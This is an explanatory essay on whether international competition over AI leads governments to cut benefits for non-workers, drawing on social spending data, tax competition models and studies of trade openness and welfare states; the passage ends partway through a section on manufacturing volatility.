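# Does international competition in AI push governments to cut support for people who do not work?

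## The question and the argument behind it

Governments compete internationally in artificial intelligence (AI) to attract AI companies and investment, to sell what those companies make, and to keep up with rival states in a technology that has military uses. AI may also leave more people without work and living on pensions, benefits and public services. The question is whether the competition leads governments to promise those people less. One familiar answer is that it must, because a government that taxes business heavily will lose business and then have no money for benefits. An equally old answer is that voters who feel exposed to foreign shocks demand more protection and get it.

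Evidence that AI is costing jobs is still thin, and much of it concerns hires that were never made. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The two organisations attribute the gap to missing hires, not layoffs, and treat AI as a possible cause. Layoffs look milder, as *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 job cuts announced by US employers from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Employers blamed AI for 28% of November's 75,321 cuts, or about 21,000 jobs, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). The same article gives an unemployment rate of 4.1% for October, which is well short of mass unemployment.

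Forecasters disagree about how AI will affect work. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts them into the alarmed, who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade; the patient, who expect the change to take several decades because firms adopt AI slowly and the systems are unreliable; and the excited, who think AI will create more work than it destroys. The question about public support is urgent if the alarmed are right, but governments have longer to answer it if the patient are.

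### Who non-workers are and what they receive

Non-workers are people of any age whose income does not come mainly from current work: pensioners, the unemployed, disabled people, carers, children, and those who have stopped looking for a job. A government's commitments to them are the cash benefits, services and legal entitlements it owes them. Displaced workers, meaning people who have lost a job or the prospect of one to imports or automation, are only one part of this population and receive a small part of the budget. The averages below are for 2019, the last year before the pandemic, and come from *Social Expenditure (SOCX) Update 2023* (2023), published by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries.

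| Programme | Who mainly relies on it | % of GDP | Rough share of public social spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age and survivors' pensions | Pensioners, widows and widowers | 7.7 | 39% |
| Health care | Everyone, older people most | 5.8 | 29% |
| Services other than health | Young children, older and disabled people | 2.3 | 12% |
| Sickness and disability cash | People too ill or disabled to work | 1.6 | 8% |
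| Family cash benefits | Children and their parents | 1.1 | 6% |
| Unemployment benefits | People who have lost a job | 0.6 | 3% |
| Other cash support | People with little other income | 0.4 | 2% |

Unemployment benefits, which most people think of first when they think of AI and jobs, make up about 3% of this spending. Halving them would reduce the total by only about 1.5%, so a large cut to the total would almost have to affect pensioners or patients.

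Countries also vary widely around these averages. In 2024, public social spending was just over 30% of GDP in Austria, Finland and France, and 15% or less in countries including Ireland, Mexico and Chile, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. Countries also differ in whom they pay. The OECD found that in Australia, Finland and the Netherlands, more than 40% of the public cash going to working-age people reached the poorest fifth of households in 2020. In Italy, Spain and Greece the figure was under 15%, because most benefits there depend on past earnings. This matters for the missing hires, because someone who never got a first job has no past earnings to insure and may have no claim at all.

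### Why spending alone misleads

Changes in social spending are a poor test of whether governments are cutting support, because spending is the number of recipients multiplied by what each one gets, and the two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a country has a GDP of €1,000 billion and one million unemployed people, each of whom used to earn €40,000 a year. The replacement rate, which is the benefit as a percentage of former earnings, is 60%. Each person receives €24,000, and the government spends €24 billion, or 2.4% of GDP. Then automation doubles the number of unemployed to two million, and the government cuts the replacement rate to 40%. Each person now receives €16,000, a third less than before, but total spending rises by a third to €32 billion. If GDP has not changed, a chart of spending as a share of GDP would show the welfare state growing from 2.4% to 3.2%.

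If the number of recipients grows by a fraction *g* and the benefit per head shrinks by a fraction *c*, total spending rises whenever (1 + *g*)(1 − *c*) is greater than 1. When the number doubles, any cut smaller than half leaves spending higher, as Allan and Scruggs (2004) point out in *Political Partisanship and Welfare State Reform in Advanced Industrial Societies*. They also offer a shorter rule, that spending rises if recipients grow by a larger percentage than benefits shrink, but this works only for small changes. If the number of recipients grows by 50% and each receives 40% less, total spending falls by a tenth.

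Their real example is Britain in the early 1980s, where social spending grew during the recession while the Conservative government was cutting entitlements. They calculate that the after-tax replacement rate for an unemployed British worker fell from 62.5% in 1975 to 35% in 1985. By 1999, 11 of the 18 rich countries they studied had cut the rate by at least five percentage points from its post-1975 peak. During the same period, scholars who looked at spending were describing the welfare state as resilient.

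Ageing has the same effect as unemployment. Public pensions rose from 6.7% to 8.1% of GDP in the average OECD country after 2000, and the OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions* estimates that the changing age structure alone would have added 2.5 points by 2017. Sowula, Gehrig and colleagues (2023), in *The end of welfare states as we know them*, found that Germany spent about the same share of GDP on pensions in 2019 as in 1980, although the elderly had grown from an average of 15% of the population in 1980–2000 to 20% in 2001–2019. The flat total meant a smaller share of GDP for each pensioner. The ratio of spending to GDP also rises when GDP falls, even if benefits don't change. Shrinking economies accounted for about half a point of the three-point jump in 2020.

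Entitlements are therefore the better thing to measure, but a replacement rate captures only part of them. Coverage and duration also matter. Sowula and colleagues report that the share of Swedish workers with unemployment insurance fell from about 87% in 1998 to 66% in 2019. In Germany, the Hartz reforms moved the long-term unemployed to basic assistance. A single person who had earned average wages and had been out of work for more than a year could expect 55% of former earnings in 2004, but 27% in 2005, after the reforms. A standard index of benefit generosity missed this drop because it tracks only the first six months of unemployment. Governments can also tighten the conditions for benefits without changing the amount. South Korea now requires people who claim repeatedly to report on their job search every two weeks instead of every four. This is one of many such changes in the OECD's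 *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits*, which covers budget measures for 2025 and 2026.

The OECD's *Restoring Public Finances* reports that 89% of member countries are taking savings measures in social protection or health care in 2025–26, but this is not evidence that competition over AI is the cause. The OECD's *Overview, key findings and strategic directions* points to ageing, health costs, defence and debt, with net interest payments up from 1.9% of GDP in 2020 to 3.3% in 2025. Anyone who attributes a benefit cut to AI competition has to show that these older pressures would not have led to it anyway.

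### Three kinds of competition

"Competition" covers at least three different things, and they need not push in the same direction.

Governments compete over where companies invest, employ staff and report their taxable profits. They do this mainly through tax competition, which means setting taxes lower than they otherwise would to attract or keep business. It becomes a race to the bottom when governments keep lowering taxes in response to each other, until all of them have lower taxes than each would choose if its choice also bound the others. Any harm to people who do not work comes through lost revenue. Companies also want power grids, roads and universities, so the same competition can raise some kinds of public spending and leave even less money for benefits.

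Competition for export sales makes exporters want lower costs. In many countries, those costs include charges on wages that fund pensions and unemployment insurance. A government can reduce these charges by cutting benefits, or it can keep the benefits and fund them through a consumption tax, which applies to imports but not exports. Meanwhile, workers in trading industries have good reason to want insurance against a slump abroad, and their demand pushes benefits up.

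Strategic rivalry is competition between states for military and political power, and it adds to government spending. NATO members have committed to spending at least 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035. The OECD estimates that this will take an average of 1.9% of GDP more than they spent in 2023. That increase is about three times what OECD countries spent on unemployment benefits in 2019. Rivalry can also directly increase the number of people who do not work. Tawil notes that US policy is to speed up the spread of AI, and that some policymakers see this as necessary to beat China. But a government that fears its neighbours may want healthy recruits and a loyal population. It also needs revenue, so it has less reason to give tax breaks.

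*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School, Cambridge's school of public policy, raises a serious objection to the whole idea of a race. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, from which many countries can gain at once. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight, and that observers have wrongly assumed that states are in the same fight. It calls the arms-race metaphor harmful for every country except the United States and China, because it makes a question of supply chains and industrial policy look like a choice of sides.

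The objection is persuasive about strategic power and growth, but less so about tax competition. France and Spain can both become richer by using AI, but only one of them can host a given data centre. A race to the bottom also requires only that each government gains by undercutting the rest, so it can happen even if the contest is not zero-sum, and they may all lose in the end.

### Two hypotheses about open economies

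Political scientists and economists argued about all this long before AI, mostly in connection with trade and mobile capital.

The compensation hypothesis is the claim that openness to trade enlarges welfare states. A country that trades heavily is affected by recessions abroad, which its government can do little to prevent. Voters who are exposed to these shocks demand protection through unemployment benefits, pensions and other transfers. Politicians who want to keep the economy open have to provide it or risk a majority for tariffs. If the same reasoning applies to AI, people who fear for their jobs will insist on larger benefits, and governments keen on the technology will fund them to win public consent.

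The efficiency hypothesis is the claim that economic openness shrinks welfare states. Because owners of capital can move it abroad, governments cut taxes on profits and the social charges that make labour expensive. They cannot replace the lost revenue by borrowing for long, because lenders charge higher interest to governments that run large deficits. They therefore cut benefits more than spending on roads or schools, which investors value. Applied to AI, the hypothesis predicts that governments will compete to attract AI companies and pay for it by cutting support for people who do not work.

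Statistical tests have produced support for each hypothesis, and also many estimates close to zero.

### The argument in six premises

The pessimistic case about AI takes the efficiency hypothesis and adds several claims to it. Set out in full, it has six premises.

1. Governments compete for mobile business by taxing it less. "Mobile" means that the income or activity can move to another jurisdiction when a government taxes it.
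2. Social spending bears the loss. Governments could borrow, raise taxes on wages, consumption or land, or cut something else, and the premise is that they mostly do not.
3. Those who lose work cannot win compensation through politics. They keep their votes, but they are too few, too scattered or too badly organised to use them well.
4. States have no reason of their own to support people they do not need. On this view governments paid for health and pensions because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI removes the need.
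5. AI makes these pressures stronger than trade did. It may displace people in many occupations at once, and shift income from wages, which are easy to tax, to the profits of a few companies that can book them almost anywhere.
6. Governments cannot agree on a common floor, meaning a minimum tax, benefit or standard that several jurisdictions bind themselves to keep.

Competition for investment creates fiscal pressure only if premises 1 and 2 are both true. If governments do not tax mobile business less, or if they make up the lost revenue without cutting social spending, non-workers lose nothing from this competition. Premise 2 matters most because the effect of strategic rivalry also depends on it. A defence build-up hurts non-workers only if governments pay for it by cutting their benefits, whatever happens to corporate tax.

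Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, governments under pressure to cut support might not do so. Voters, the state's own interest, or an agreement between governments could each prevent the cuts if strong enough. Premises 3, 4 and 6 respectively rule these out, and the pessimist's conclusion depends on all three. Premise 5 concerns the strength of the pressure. If it is false, the pressure remains but is about as strong as the pressure from trade was, and the history of trade becomes a fair guide to what AI will do.

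Each premise can be true for some groups and false for others. Support is much easier to cut for people who have not yet claimed it than for pensioners, who are numerous and vote. Britain's 2025 Universal Credit Act, for example, lowers a key means-tested disability payment from the equivalent of €112 a week to €58, but only for new claimants.

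## Competition for capital and what it did to taxes

The pessimistic argument starts from the premise that governments compete for mobile businesses by taxing them less. Economists have had a formal model of this competition since 1986, and they can now compare it with several decades of tax records. Company tax rates fell much as the model predicts, but revenue from those taxes mostly held up, which the model does not predict.

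### The standard model

George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, and John Wilson (1986), in *A Theory of Interregional Tax Competition*, independently developed much the same model. They were writing about towns and regions, but the logic also applies to countries.

The model has many small, identical jurisdictions. People stay where they are, capital moves freely, and the total amount of capital is fixed. Each extra unit of capital in a jurisdiction earns less than the last, because more machines share the same workers and land. Each government taxes capital to fund a public service that its residents value.

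Owners move their capital until it earns the same after tax everywhere. A small jurisdiction cannot change that common return. If it raises its tax by one percentage point, capital leaves until the scarcer capital that remains earns one point more before tax. The owners of capital end up no worse off, and residents bear the cost through lower wages, because workers have less capital to work with.

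The government also collects less than it hoped, because its tax base (the income or wealth that a tax applies to) has shrunk. If the base shrinks by ε% when the tax rate rises by 1% of its current level, raising one more euro costs residents 1/(1 − ε) euros. When ε is 0.2, the cost is €1.25, so a government that cares about its residents will not spend another euro on a service even if they value that extra spending at €1.20.

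Capital that leaves one jurisdiction because of a tax goes to others, where it raises wages and tax revenue. Across all jurisdictions, no capital is lost, so raising a euro of tax revenue costs only a euro. Each government ignores the gain to its neighbours, so all of them tax capital too lightly and provide less than their residents want.

### Two countries and 200 units of capital

A simple version of the 1986 model has two countries that share 200 units of capital. Capital in each country earns 0.12 minus 0.0002 times the amount of capital there, so 100 units earn 10% a year. Each government taxes a percentage of the capital's value and seeks only to maximise its own revenue, whereas governments in the original model care about their residents' welfare.

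Capital moves until after-tax returns are equal:

0.12 − 0.0002*K*₁ − *t*₁ = 0.12 − 0.0002*K*₂ − *t*₂

Because *K*₁ and *K*₂ add up to 200, this gives *K*₁ = 100 − 2,500(*t*₁ − *t*₂). A country that taxes one percentage point more than the other has 75 units instead of the 100 it would have if the rates were equal. Country 1's revenue is *t*₁ × *K*₁, which is highest when *t*₁ = 0.02 + 0.5*t*₂. So if the other country cuts its tax by one point, the best reply is to cut by half a point. Each country's rate is the best reply to the other's only when both tax at 4%.

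| Tax in A | Tax in B | Capital in A | Capital in B | Revenue of A | Revenue of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 100 | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 6% | 125 | 75 | 6.25 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 87.5 | 112.5 | 4.38 | 5.06 |
| 4% | 4% | 100 | 100 | 4 | 4 |

If each country kept its tax rate at 6%, each would raise 6. But either could cut its rate to 5% and raise 6.25, leaving the other with 4.5. The other would then do best by cutting to 4.5%, and the two would continue making smaller and smaller cuts until both were at 4% and raised 4. Neither would then gain by changing its rate alone. Moving to 3% or 5%, for example, would raise only 3.75.

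The outcome depends on how easily capital moves. If returns fall half as fast when capital concentrates in one country, by 0.0001 per unit of capital instead of 0.0002, a one-point difference in tax moves 50 units of capital instead of 25. Each country then settles on a 2% tax and raises 2 units of revenue.

### What weakens the race

Some profits, such as those of a mine, a port or a supermarket chain, are tied to a place. If each country in the example has another 50 units of capital that can't move and has to tax all capital at one rate, both settle on 6% instead of 4%, because a tax cut also loses revenue from the capital that would have stayed anyway.

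Governments can get around this by taxing mobile businesses less than others. Swiss cantons did so for "status firms", companies with mainly foreign income, which paid no cantonal or municipal tax on what they earned abroad. Between 2003 and 2018, the taxable profits of status firms grew by 271%, compared with 93% for ordinary firms, according to a chapter by Brülhart and colleagues in Agrawal, Poterba and Zidar's *Policy Responses to Tax Competition* (2025). Some of that difference may come from firms that switched to the privileged status.

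Country size also matters. If one country has three times the population of the other, with the same 200 units of capital between them and the same returns for any given amount of capital per head, the large country settles on a tax rate of about 6.2% and the small one on about 4.4%. Both rates are higher than two equal countries would choose. The small country sets the lower rate because a cut loses revenue on only a little capital at home and can attract a lot from abroad. It ends up with about 50% more revenue per head than the large one. It would lose revenue if both countries agreed to hold at 6%, which is relevant to proposals for a common minimum rate.

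Actual tax rates fit this pattern loosely. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, calculates an average statutory corporate rate of 23.58% across 181 jurisdictions in 2025, or 26.04% when larger economies are given more weight. Beznoska and Hentze, in *The unanimity rule and corporate tax revenue in the EU*, found that smaller EU countries had increased their corporate tax revenue significantly. They attribute the increase to special incentives such as patent boxes, which tax income from patents at a lower rate.

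Other taxes protect public spending without slowing the race to cut capital taxes. They may even speed it up, since a government that can raise its sales tax can replace revenue it loses by cutting its tax on capital. In the 1986 model, services are underfunded only because governments have to rely on taxing capital. If they could levy a fixed charge on every resident, including pensioners and unemployed people, they would drop the capital tax to zero and fund the services in full.

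### Competition as a check on government

Some economists think tax competition does more good than harm. Charles Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, compared people choosing between towns with different services and taxes to shoppers choosing between goods. A town that wastes money loses residents to towns that do not. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan (1980), in *The Power to Tax*, assumed that governments try to collect as much revenue as they can and that elections do little to stop them, so the threat that taxpayers will leave is a useful restraint.

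The two governments in the worked example are the kind that Brennan and Buchanan feared. When both tax at 6%, they collect 12 between them, and the owners of capital keep a return of 4%. When competition brings both rates down to 4%, the governments collect 8 and the owners keep 6%. Whether the public loses depends on what the governments would have done with the 4 they no longer collect.

The benign view is weak for people who do not work, even if it is right about waste. Tiebout's argument works for roads and schools, which the people who pay for them also use. A disability pension mostly goes to someone other than the taxpayer who funds it, and a taxpayer seeking the best value would choose a town that does not offer one. Tiebout avoided the problem by assuming that everyone lived on dividends and could move without regard to jobs. Competition between governments could therefore improve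 how public services are run while making redistribution harder to fund.

### Tax rates fell, but revenue did not

The average corporate tax rate in the OECD was 46.2% in the 1980s, 37.5% in the 1990s, 31.3% in the 2000s and 26.7% in the 2010s, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The average for a broader group that includes poorer countries fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*. The decline then stopped, with the average at 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026. During that period, governments agreed on a global minimum tax and began to apply it.

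Average revenue from corporate income tax, however, rose from 2.5% of GDP in 2000 to 3.5% in 2023, and from 12.3% to 17.3% of all tax revenue, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues*, which covers 135 jurisdictions. The Cato Institute uses similar figures for OECD countries to dispute Janet Yellen's suggestion, made when she was US treasury secretary, that tax competition had left governments short of money.

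Fuest, Hugger and Wildgruber, in *Why is corporate tax revenue stable while tax rates fall?*, used company accounts from 1995 to 2016 and found that revenue held steady because a large increase in profits offset the lower rates. Operating earnings, depreciation and financial profits contributed about equally on average, though the mix differed between sectors and countries. For example, if profits grow from 8% of GDP to 12.8% while the tax rate falls from 40% to 25%, revenue stays at 3.2% of GDP.

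How much money governments gave up by cutting corporate tax rates depends on why profits grew. They gave up little if lower rates led companies to invest more, but a lot if profits would have grown anyway, even though revenue never fell. Some business owners may also have incorporated to pay the lower corporate rate, which would have moved revenue from personal to corporate tax.

The evidence on growth does not favour the generous reading. Gechert and Heimberger (2021), in *Do Corporate Tax Cuts Boost Economic Growth?*, pooled 441 estimates from 42 studies and found that studies reporting a boost to growth were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they could not rule out that corporate taxes have no effect on growth. The United States is also an awkward case for the Cato Institute's argument. By the institute's own figures, American corporate tax revenue fell from an average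 of 1.9% of GDP in 2010–2017 to 1.0% in 2018 and 2019, which the institute attributes to Congress cutting the federal rate from 35% to 21%.

The recent stability of headline rates may also hide tax cuts, because governments can leave the rate alone and let companies deduct more. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (Ducept and Godar, 2025) examined the accounts of more than 40,000 affiliates of multinationals in the EU. The share of profit that these companies paid in tax fell faster than the statutory rate, and changes to the tax base explained 24% of the fall. A policy note on the same research, *The New Face of Corporate Tax Competition* (Ducept, Godar and Parrinello, 2025), puts the fall at 2.7 percentage points between 2014 and 2022. All the reforms together cost governments a modest 3.5% of the corporate tax they collected from these firms.

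### Do governments cut because others cut?

Tax rates may have fallen for reasons other than competition between governments. Many governments may have adopted the same economic ideas at the same time, or voters may have compared their own taxes with those in neighboring countries. Researchers therefore estimate how much one country's rate responds to rates elsewhere. In the worked example, it moves half a point for every one-point change abroad. The response is much harder to estimate in real data because researchers must decide which foreign countries matter and how much weight to give each.

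Heimberger (2021), in *Corporate tax competition*, combined 604 such estimates from 33 studies. He concluded that competition is real, and he found no consistent sign that journals had filtered out studies with the opposite result. The size of the estimates depended on how researchers weighted other countries and on their statistical methods. *Do jurisdictions compete on taxes?*, a similar review that also covers other taxes and local governments, found tax competition in every country studied, but no growth in it over time.

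Tax bases respond to tax rates, as the model requires, but less than in the worked example. *International Corporate Tax Avoidance*, by Beer, de Mooij and Liu, reviews estimates of profit shifting, or reporting profits in a low-tax country regardless of where the company earned them. On average, a corporate tax rate one percentage point lower is associated with 1% more reported profit, and the effect has tended to grow. In the worked example, a 4% tax on capital that earns 10% equals a 40% tax on profit, and raising that 40% rate by one percentage point drives away about 2.5% of the base.

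A government that raises its corporate tax rate from 25% to 26% and loses 1% of its tax base collects 25.74 for every 25 it collected before, or about 3% more. On these numbers, most governments could raise more money by taxing companies more, even if no other government did. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Taxation*, written for members of the US Congress, argues that the rate that raises the most revenue is probably no lower than 70%. Its reasoning is that new investment lowers the return on capital, so a tax cut increases total profits by less than it increases investment.

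If governments cut rates that were still bringing in money, they must have wanted something besides revenue. Jobs, investment and party politics are obvious possible motives. *Partisan Politics in Corporate Tax Competition* (Osterloh and Debus, 2009) added ideology to the Zodrow–Mieszkowski model of tax competition and tested it on about 30 years of European data. Governments led by the left set higher corporate taxes, and a party's support for the welfare state was an especially strong predictor. Governments clearly still had some choice over tax rates, though competition narrowed it.

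Averages also hide places where competition is severe. Each of Germany's roughly 11,000 municipalities sets its own rate of tax on business profits within a federal framework. In *Fiscal Consequences of Corporate Tax Avoidance*, Bilicka, Dubinina and Janský (2026) compared municipalities that raised the rate between 2008 and 2019 with others that left it unchanged. Where many local firms belonged to multinationals with a tax-haven subsidiary, revenue from the tax fell after the increase. The firms did not measurably reduce their real operations there, so they probably moved profits abroad on paper.

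Brülhart and colleagues cite estimates that ending profit shifting would enlarge the corporate tax base by up to 20% in the EU, 10% in the United States and 5% in developing countries, while tax havens would lose 55% of theirs. Large multinationals, the companies best placed to shift profits, contributed an average of 44.5% of corporate tax revenue across 60 jurisdictions in 2023, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026).

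### From capital to wages and consumption

In *Capital Taxation, Development, and Globalization*, Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues (2024) have the longest record of who paid more when taxes on capital fell. They gathered tax and income data for 154 countries from 1965, or the earliest available year, to 2018. For each year they divided all the taxes collected on capital by all the income from capital, and did the same for labour. Corporate, property and wealth taxes count as taxes on capital. Payroll taxes, social contributions and most of the personal income tax count as taxes on labour.

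These effective rates measure what governments collected after exemptions, avoidance and evasion. In rich countries, the effective rate on capital fell from 38–39% in the late 1960s to 32–33% in the late 2010s. The rate on corporate profits alone fell from 27% to 19%. Taxes on labour rose in both rich and poor countries, and the world average went from 16% to 25%. Part of that increase paid for larger pension and health systems, so not all of it replaced taxes on capital.

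To show that openness contributed to the shift, researchers have to account for the effect of taxes on trade. Egger, Nigai and Strecker (2019), in *The Taxing Deed of Globalization*, estimated each country's trade costs by comparing how much it bought from other countries with how much it bought from itself. They then used only the changes in openness that resulted from changes in those costs. They also built income tax calculators for many countries to work out what people at each income level owed. Their analysis covers 65 countries from 1980 to 2007.

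The 2016 draft of *The Taxing Deed of Globalization* reports what happened to each kind of revenue. In OECD countries from 1994 to 2007, a 10% rise in trade relative to everything a country buys had roughly these effects:

| Revenue | Change, in points of GDP |
|---|---|
| Taxes paid by employees | +0.5 |
| Taxes on goods and services | +0.5 |
| Taxes paid by firms | −0.1 (not distinguishable from zero) |
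| Other taxes | −0.3 |
| All taxes | +0.6 |

Total revenue rose, whereas a simple race to the bottom would have lowered it. Employees and consumers paid the increase, while firms paid no more than before. However, "taxes paid by firms" includes both corporate tax and employers' social contributions, so the figures don't show what happened to taxes on profits alone.

Egger and colleagues also found that before 1994, greater openness in OECD countries went with a heavier tax burden on high-earning employees. From 1994 to 2007, it reduced the burden on the top 1% by 0.59 to 1.45 percentage points. It raised the median earner's burden by only 0.03 to 0.05 points, according to their summary for Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax-policy blog.

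Both numbers are probably shares of all the tax that employees pay, which is how the draft defines the relative burden. If so, the top 1% and the median earners are each one group out of a hundred. The second number is much smaller than the first, but if 35 groups in the middle each take on an extra 0.04 points, they cover the 1.4 points that the top group no longer pays. The draft also estimated that openness had raised the tax rate of middle earners by about 1.5 points, but the published abstract does not include that figure, so it deserves less weight.

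### Poorer countries taxed capital more

In developing countries, the effective tax rate on capital rose from 10% in 1989 to 18% in 2018. It rose from 6% to 24% in China, from 7% to 27% in Brazil and from 5% to 12% in India. Without China, the overall rate rose from 10% to 15%. Bachas and colleagues tried 54 combinations of the assumptions behind their figures, and the rate rose by between 6.4 and 10.3 percentage points in every one.

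They think trade helped to cause this. Their first test used seven countries that cut their tariffs sharply, including Mexico in 1985, India in 1991 and China in 2001. They compared each country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that had closely matched it over the previous ten years. After the tariff cuts, the effective tax rate on capital rose by 4 to 5 percentage points relative to the control, and the rate on labour rose by about 2. Seven countries is a small sample. Several of them also made other reforms a few years later, so the early part of the increase is the most convincing.

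A second test used differences in the cost of trading, including those that arise when oil prices go up and a country's largest cities are far from a port. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of trade openness among developing countries raised the tax rate on capital by 8.9 percentage points and total tax revenue by 5.9% of net domestic product (GDP minus the wear and tear on capital). More than half of the extra revenue came from corporate income tax. By the paper's estimate, trade accounts for about a third of the rise in capital taxation since 1989.

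Trade helps large companies grow, and large companies are easier to tax than street traders and family workshops. Between 1989 and 2018, the corporate share of output in developing countries rose from 53% to 62%, while the share of the self-employed and other unincorporated businesses fell from 32% to 20%. In Rwandan tax records, companies more exposed to trade grew larger and paid a higher share of their profits in tax.

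Governments in developing countries still competed by cutting statutory corporate rates as their economies opened, but the growth of the corporate sector outweighed the cuts. Bachas and colleagues found no such gain in rich countries, where most business was already in companies visible to the tax office, and statutory rates there fell further. So the argument that openness erodes taxes on capital fits rich countries much better than poor ones. Even after the increase, developing countries taxed capital at little more than half the rate of rich ones.

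### When there is another tax to raise

Whether a government can make up lost corporate tax depends on which other taxes it controls. Bilicka and colleagues found that countries from which multinationals shift more profit have lower corporate tax revenue and higher revenue from indirect taxes such as VAT, though something else about those countries may explain this correlation. The German municipalities, for which the evidence is firmer, did not make up the loss. Bilicka and colleagues treat the property tax as the only other rate available to the municipalities. The municipalities did not raise it to cover the loss, and their total tax revenue fell.

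National governments have more options, but these affect non-workers differently. A pensioner pays little or no tax on wages, so a shift towards taxing work costs her little or nothing directly, while a shift towards taxing consumption raises the prices she pays. If VAT goes from 20% to 22% and shops pass on the whole increase, a benefit of €1,000 spent entirely on taxed goods buys about €16 less than before. Unless the government raises benefits in line with prices, their real value falls even though entitlements stay the same.

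Competition led rich countries to tax companies at lower rates, as premise 1 states, but it did not cause government revenue to collapse. Profits grew enough to sustain corporate tax revenue, and governments largely replaced the capital taxes they gave up with taxes on work and consumption. This substitution may fail if AI reduces taxable wages.

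## Trade openness and social spending across countries

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is that tax competition leads governments to cut social spending. Rich countries raised other taxes, so they did not have to cut benefits for lack of revenue, but they may still have cut them to hold down labour costs or deficits. Most of the evidence compares countries' trade openness (exports plus imports as a share of GDP) with their government spending, rather than tracing the effect of lost corporate tax revenue on benefits. The earliest comparisons contradicted the premise, because the countries that traded most had the largest governments.

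### Small countries with large governments

David Cameron, an American political scientist, came across this pattern while studying inequality. In 1976 he found that, among 12 rich countries, incomes after tax were more equal where left-wing parties had governed and where governments collected more revenue. The Netherlands was an exception, because the left had seldom governed there, yet public revenue had grown more since 1960, relative to GDP, than in any of the other countries, and incomes were the most equal. Cameron (2006) recalled in a short history of the article that followed that revenue had also grown unusually fast in Belgium and Ireland without much left-wing government.

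Cameron's *The Expansion of the Public Economy* (1978) tested five explanations for the growth of government in 18 rich countries: economic growth, reliance on indirect taxes that voters hardly notice, party politics, the structure of government, and exposure to international markets. Openness was the best single predictor. Cameron thought openness enlarged government by strengthening unions. Open economies tended to have a few large employers, whose workers could organise easily, and strong unions then supported left-wing parties and pressed for benefits. But he measured the size of government by its revenue, so his result does not show that pensions or unemployment benefits were higher.

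In *Small States in World Markets*, Peter Katzenstein (1985) studied seven small European countries (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland) that depended too much on trade to shut out foreign goods. They let competition in and used deals between government, employers and unions to compensate the people it hurt. Katzenstein's history is detailed, but he studied only countries that were both small and open, which makes it hard to tell whether openness or something else they had in common led to their welfare states.

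### Rodrik's insurance argument

Rodrik (1998), in *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, extended the comparison to more than 100 rich and poor countries. He used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how government size varies with openness among otherwise similar countries. More open countries tended to have bigger governments. This pattern held for most kinds of government spending, and it remained when he controlled for a wide range of other differences between countries.

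Rodrik's explanation was that trade exposes people to risk. If a country exports only copper and the copper price halves, its terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports) worsen. The same exports buy half as many imports, and incomes fall across the economy. People on the public payroll are safer, so a larger government works as a kind of insurance, and voters in a country that depends on volatile export prices should want more of it.

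This can be tested by letting the effect of openness depend on risk:

government size = *a* + *b* × openness + *c* × risk + *d* × (openness × risk)

One more point of openness now changes government size by *b* + *d* × risk. Suppose *b* is −0.05, *d* is 0.02, and risk is the typical yearly percentage change in the terms of trade. An extra point of openness then lowers government size by 0.01 points in a country with a risk of 2 and raises it by 0.15 points in a country with a risk of 10. If insurance is the whole explanation, *d* should be positive and *b* about zero or negative. The working-paper version of *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* reports this result for both terms-of-trade risk and dependence on a few export products.

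Rodrik relied heavily on data on government consumption, which consists mostly of public employees' pay and purchases of goods and services and excludes cash benefits. He reasoned that many poor countries cannot run an unemployment insurance scheme and use public jobs instead. Those jobs protect the people who hold them but do little for a widow or a disabled person.

Rodrik was also less optimistic than many who cited him. In *Trade, Social Insurance, and the Limits to Globalization*, a paper from about the same time, he argued that economic integration increases the demand for social insurance but makes the tax base too mobile to fund it. On that view, the compensation and efficiency hypotheses are both right, and the effect on social spending depends on which force is stronger.

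Country size offers a simpler explanation for the correlation. Alesina and Wacziarg (1997), in *Openness, Country Size and the Government*, showed that small countries trade more relative to GDP and also have larger public sectors. A country of five million needs a parliament, a tax office and embassies just as a country of fifty million does, but has fewer people to pay for them. Bergh (2020) reviews the dispute that followed in *The Compensation Hypothesis Revisited and Reversed*. Controlling for population weakened the correlation Rodrik had found. Ram (2009) found it again in data covering 154 countries and 41 years, but Jetter and Parmeter (2015) found that his result might depend on which edition of the dataset he used.

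### Lost factory and farm jobs as the cause

Rodrik's argument holds only if trade makes jobs and incomes less secure. Iversen and Cusack (2000), in *The Causes of Welfare State Expansion*, doubted that it does. A factory that sells in ten countries can offset a slump in one with sales in the other nine. Trade adds to risk only if foreign markets are more volatile than the home market, or if it leads a country to concentrate on products that all do badly at the same time.

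They checked this for manufacturing in 16 rich countries between 1970 and 1993, measuring volatility by how far yearly growth in output, employment and wages typically strayed from its average (the standard deviation). Countries that exported more of their manufactures did not have more volatile manufacturing. Manufacturing was also no more volatile than private community and personal services, which countries hardly trade.

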